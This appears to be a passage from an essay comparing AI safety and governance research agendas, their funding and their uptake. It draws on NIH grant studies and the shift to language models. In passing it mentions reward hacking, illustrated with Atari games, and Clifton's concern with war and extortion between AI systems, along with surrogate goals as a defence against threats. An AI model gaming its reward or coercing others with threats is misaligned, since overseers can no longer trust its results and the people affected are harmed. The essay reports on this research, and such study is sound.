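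Since then, the centre has become an independent organisation (in 2021), and governments have passed laws and founded institutes to test AI models. Very little of this can be traced to the agenda. Officials had obvious reasons to act after ChatGPT came out, and the phrase "AI governance" is natural enough that people could have arrived at it without the agenda. The clearest use of the agenda is in teaching. One course assigned Dafoe's sections on international security and ideal governance in its fourth week.

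The comparison with *Open Problems* is still useful because Dafoe was the lead author of both agendas. Both had an organisation and donors behind them, although *Open Problems* called for new training environments and the other agenda proposed no experiments. This suggests that some of the influence of *Open Problems* came from Dafoe's skill at bringing people and money together rather than from its content. The comparison also shows that experiments are a poor test of an agenda in a field where researchers mostly use interviews, history and theory.

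### The same subject in the same year

The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) published its agenda, *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (Clifton 2020), in January 2020, eleven months before *Open Problems*. The Effective Altruism Foundation had already shared it as *EAF Research agenda*, with an invitation to anyone who wanted to work on the questions. The agenda covers much of the same ground as *Open Problems*, including commitment and social dilemmas, and cites several of the same experiments. But it is about preventing catastrophes such as war and extortion between powerful AI systems, while *Open Problems* is mostly about what people could gain from cooperating.

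In one of its examples, two countries dispute a territory worth 10 to each of them. Both accept that the first has a 60% chance of winning a war, and each would lose 2 by fighting, whoever wins. If they fight, the first can expect 0.6 × 10 − 2 = 4 and the second 0.4 × 10 − 2 = 2. If they let a simulator they both trust choose the winner at the same odds, they can expect 6 and 4. Rational parties therefore don't have to fight just because a territory can't be divided. Clifton concludes that the more important causes of conflict are promises that nobody can trust and private information that each side has reason to misrepresent. AI systems might change both, for instance if they could inspect each other's workings.

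Little work followed, and most of it came from people close to the agenda. Clifton and Dafoe co-wrote a paper in 2021 on agents that disagree about what is fair. The same year, Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer developed the theory behind "surrogate goals". An owner gives an agent something harmless to care about, so that anyone making threats will threaten that instead. Clifton had discussed the idea but took it from earlier writing by Tobias Baumann, so the agenda may not have prompted Oesterheld and Conitzer's paper. In June 2024, CLR announced plans for more empirical work, according to a note on Clifton's agenda page. BlueDot Narrated's *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* is a recording of the agenda's first two sections for people taking BlueDot's courses.

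Clifton's agenda has some links to the donor behind the Cooperative AI Foundation, but they don't show that the donor paid for it. The title page lists Clifton at the "Polaris Research Institute" as well as at CLR, and the donor was later called Polaris Ventures, though the shared name is only a hint of a connection. A firmer link is that Clifton later worked for the donor and had a seat on the foundation's board. Clifton also co-wrote the foundation's 2025 report on multi-agent risks, which gives conflict much more space than *Open Problems* did. Some of the concerns in Clifton's agenda thus reached a wider audience through the organisation that grew up around *Open Problems*.

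The two agendas on cooperation show that an agenda's subject and date don't determine how much uptake it gets. They don't show what does, because *Open Problems* had both seven authors at DeepMind and a $15 million foundation, and the effects of the two can't be separated.

### Seven agendas side by side

The last column of the table is a judgement about research and organisations, not about citations.

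| Agenda | Runnable experiments | Authors able to do the work | Dedicated money | Term that others adopted | Fit with the methods of its day | Uptake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Concrete Problems* (June 2016) | Yes, for every problem | Yes, especially at OpenAI | No separate fund | "Reward hacking", "scalable oversight" | Good for most problems | Large for human feedback, small but clear for side effects |
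| MIRI's agenda (July 2016) | Few | Yes, but they mostly did other work | MIRI planned to give it half its research time | "Impact measures", in a small circle | Poor | Very little |
| Dafoe's governance agenda (August 2018) | None | Yes, at an existing centre | Yes, for the centre | None that it introduced | Good for social science | Hard to separate from the growth of the field |
| Leike's agenda (November 2018) | Some | Yes, at DeepMind and then OpenAI | Laboratory budgets | "Recursive reward modelling", among safety researchers | Good | Large, but mostly through Leike's own teams |
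| Clifton's agenda (January 2020) | Few | Yes, at CLR | Some staff time | None widely | Good for game theory, mixed for machine learning | Small |
| ARCHES (May 2020) | Few | For some directions | No | "Existential safety", mainly at one funder | Poor for the parts on many people and systems | Small |
| *Open Problems* (December 2020) | A call for training environments | Yes, mainly at DeepMind | $15 million | "Cooperative AI" | Good | Moderate, with shared contests and a foundation |

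Whether an agenda offered runnable experiments clearly distinguishes the two agendas of 2016, but it matters less in other cases. Interpretability research grew quickly without a runnable experiment, and research on side effects stayed small for years even though it had a ready-made one.

Authors who could do the work took part in nearly every success, from human feedback to Melting Pot. The main exception is MIRI, whose authors had the skills and the time but turned to more promising mathematics. Work on side effects is the opposite exception, because it succeeded even though the people who designed the penalties had not written the agenda.

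An agenda's funding was a poor predictor of its technical results. *Concrete Problems* had no fund and led to the most research, while MIRI planned to spend half its research time on its agenda but did little of the planned work. Money seems to have mattered more for activities that no single team would organise, such as contests, summer schools and fellowships.

Of the factors that shape an agenda's influence, whether others adopt its terms matters least. A funder adopted the term "existential safety", but no one pursued most of the twenty-nine directions in ARCHES. The idea of "surrogate goals" led to good theoretical work, although few people know the term.

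Fit with the methods of the day has the fewest exceptions but is also the easiest to misjudge in hindsight. In 2016, small simulated worlds looked like a better fit than paying people to compare a model's behaviour, which many machine-learning researchers considered impractical. Someone filling in this column then would probably have rated side effects higher.

Seven cases are too few to separate the effects of five factors, particularly when the factors are correlated. Authors at a large laboratory, for example, tend to propose experiments that suit its methods, and their employer pays for the work. The table also includes only agendas that people still remember. Another agenda may have had experiments, money and capable authors and still been forgotten, in which case it would be missing from the table.

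### What it costs to change a scientist's direction

Research on other sciences gives a better idea of what money can do. The economist Kyle Myers studied grants from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the American agency for medical research, which sometimes sets aside $2–3 million for projects on a narrow topic such as brain tumours in children. Because of unrelated budget limits, some scientists won grants while others with equally good proposals did not, so comparing them shows what the grant did. Winners published more than losers, and their papers were closer to the grant's topic, but both effects faded after four to five years (Myers 2019, *Scientist led or mission oriented*).

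Myers also estimated the price of a change in direction from scientists' decisions about whether to apply. A scientist would expect roughly $4 million to make a new project 30% different from past work, a common amount of change in the data. An earlier version of the study, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), reported that a shift of one standard deviation, which Myers calls a small difference in practice, takes four times the usual funds, or an extra $1 million a year.

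Scientists paid far more attention to how close a topic was to their own work than to the size of the grant. According to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), being in the top percentile for similarity had roughly 100 times the effect of being at the 80th. But Myers (2020) found in *The Elasticity of Science* that targeted grants attract more productive scientists, which may more than make up for the extra cost.

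The sums in cooperative AI are small by comparison. The foundation's first twelve listed grants averaged about $260,000 and totaled about $3.1 million, less than the cost of moving one biomedical scientist by 30%. The donor's entire $15 million would pay for fewer than four such moves, and the 2026 joint call, worth up to $10 million, would pay for at most two and a half.

The dollar figure probably doesn't apply to computer science. A biomedical laboratory needs staff, equipment and years of specialised training, while a researcher who already trains game-playing agents can switch to a mixed-motive game fairly cheaply. The importance of similarity is more likely to hold. Some of the foundation's recipients already worked on closely related problems, so the grants probably helped them do more of that work and changed few people's direction.

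A small budget for bringing people to an agenda's new topic probably goes furthest when it is spent on students, because they have not yet specialised. The foundation's highest-ranked doctoral fellows can receive $40,000 a year for three years, or $120,000 in all, so $4 million would support 33. The foundation has existed for only about five years, and the fading that Myers found is a reason to wait before judging the result.

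### Age, standing, growth and language models

An agenda's age explains much of the difference in citations but little of the difference in how much researchers took it up. MIRI's agenda is almost exactly as old as *Concrete Problems*. Leike's is more than two years younger than MIRI's but led to far more work. ARCHES and *Open Problems* came out in the same year but had very different histories.

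The authors' standing is harder to rule out as an explanation. The agendas with the most uptake all had authors at Google, DeepMind or OpenAI, and researchers may have paid more attention to them for that reason. Individual reputations can't fully explain the difference in uptake, though, since Krueger co-wrote both Leike's agenda and ARCHES. Leike's agenda did well because one of its authors later ran a team with the people and computers to carry it out. A famous employer therefore helps by attracting readers and by funding the work, and the funding had the more visible effect here.

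Machine learning grew enormously over these years, which gave every agenda more potential readers. This growth may have widened the gap between the two agendas that appeared in the same summer, though it can't alone explain why they fared so differently when their problems overlapped. Most newcomers knew how to train a neural network and few knew mathematical logic, so many more of them could work on the experiments in *Concrete Problems* than on MIRI's theory.

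The shift to language models is the strongest rival explanation. In 2018 Leike and colleagues described their plan in terms of reinforcement learning agents and illustrated reward hacking with Atari games. They also guessed that alignment might be easier for systems that had already learned concepts close to human intentions. Language models did learn many such concepts from text, and Leike argued in *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022) that recent developments had made AI systems more favourable to alignment than they first looked. With language models, developers also had a product that needed human feedback, and people could read and compare its outputs.

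The same shift made the toy environments less relevant. A method that compares every state of a small grid has no obvious use in a chatbot, and research on side effects attracted much less attention until language models began to edit files and run commands. Cooperative AI researchers adapted sooner, moving their contest from Melting Pot to Concordia within a year. An agenda's success therefore depended partly on a change in technology that most of its readers did not foresee.

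That change was not entirely luck, however. Christiano was already trying human feedback on language models in 2017, and Amodei worked on the scaling research that led laboratories to build larger ones. Both had co-written *Concrete Problems*, and they helped bring about the conditions that favoured one of its five problems. Researchers who worked on vases and gridworlds had no comparable influence over what the industry built next.
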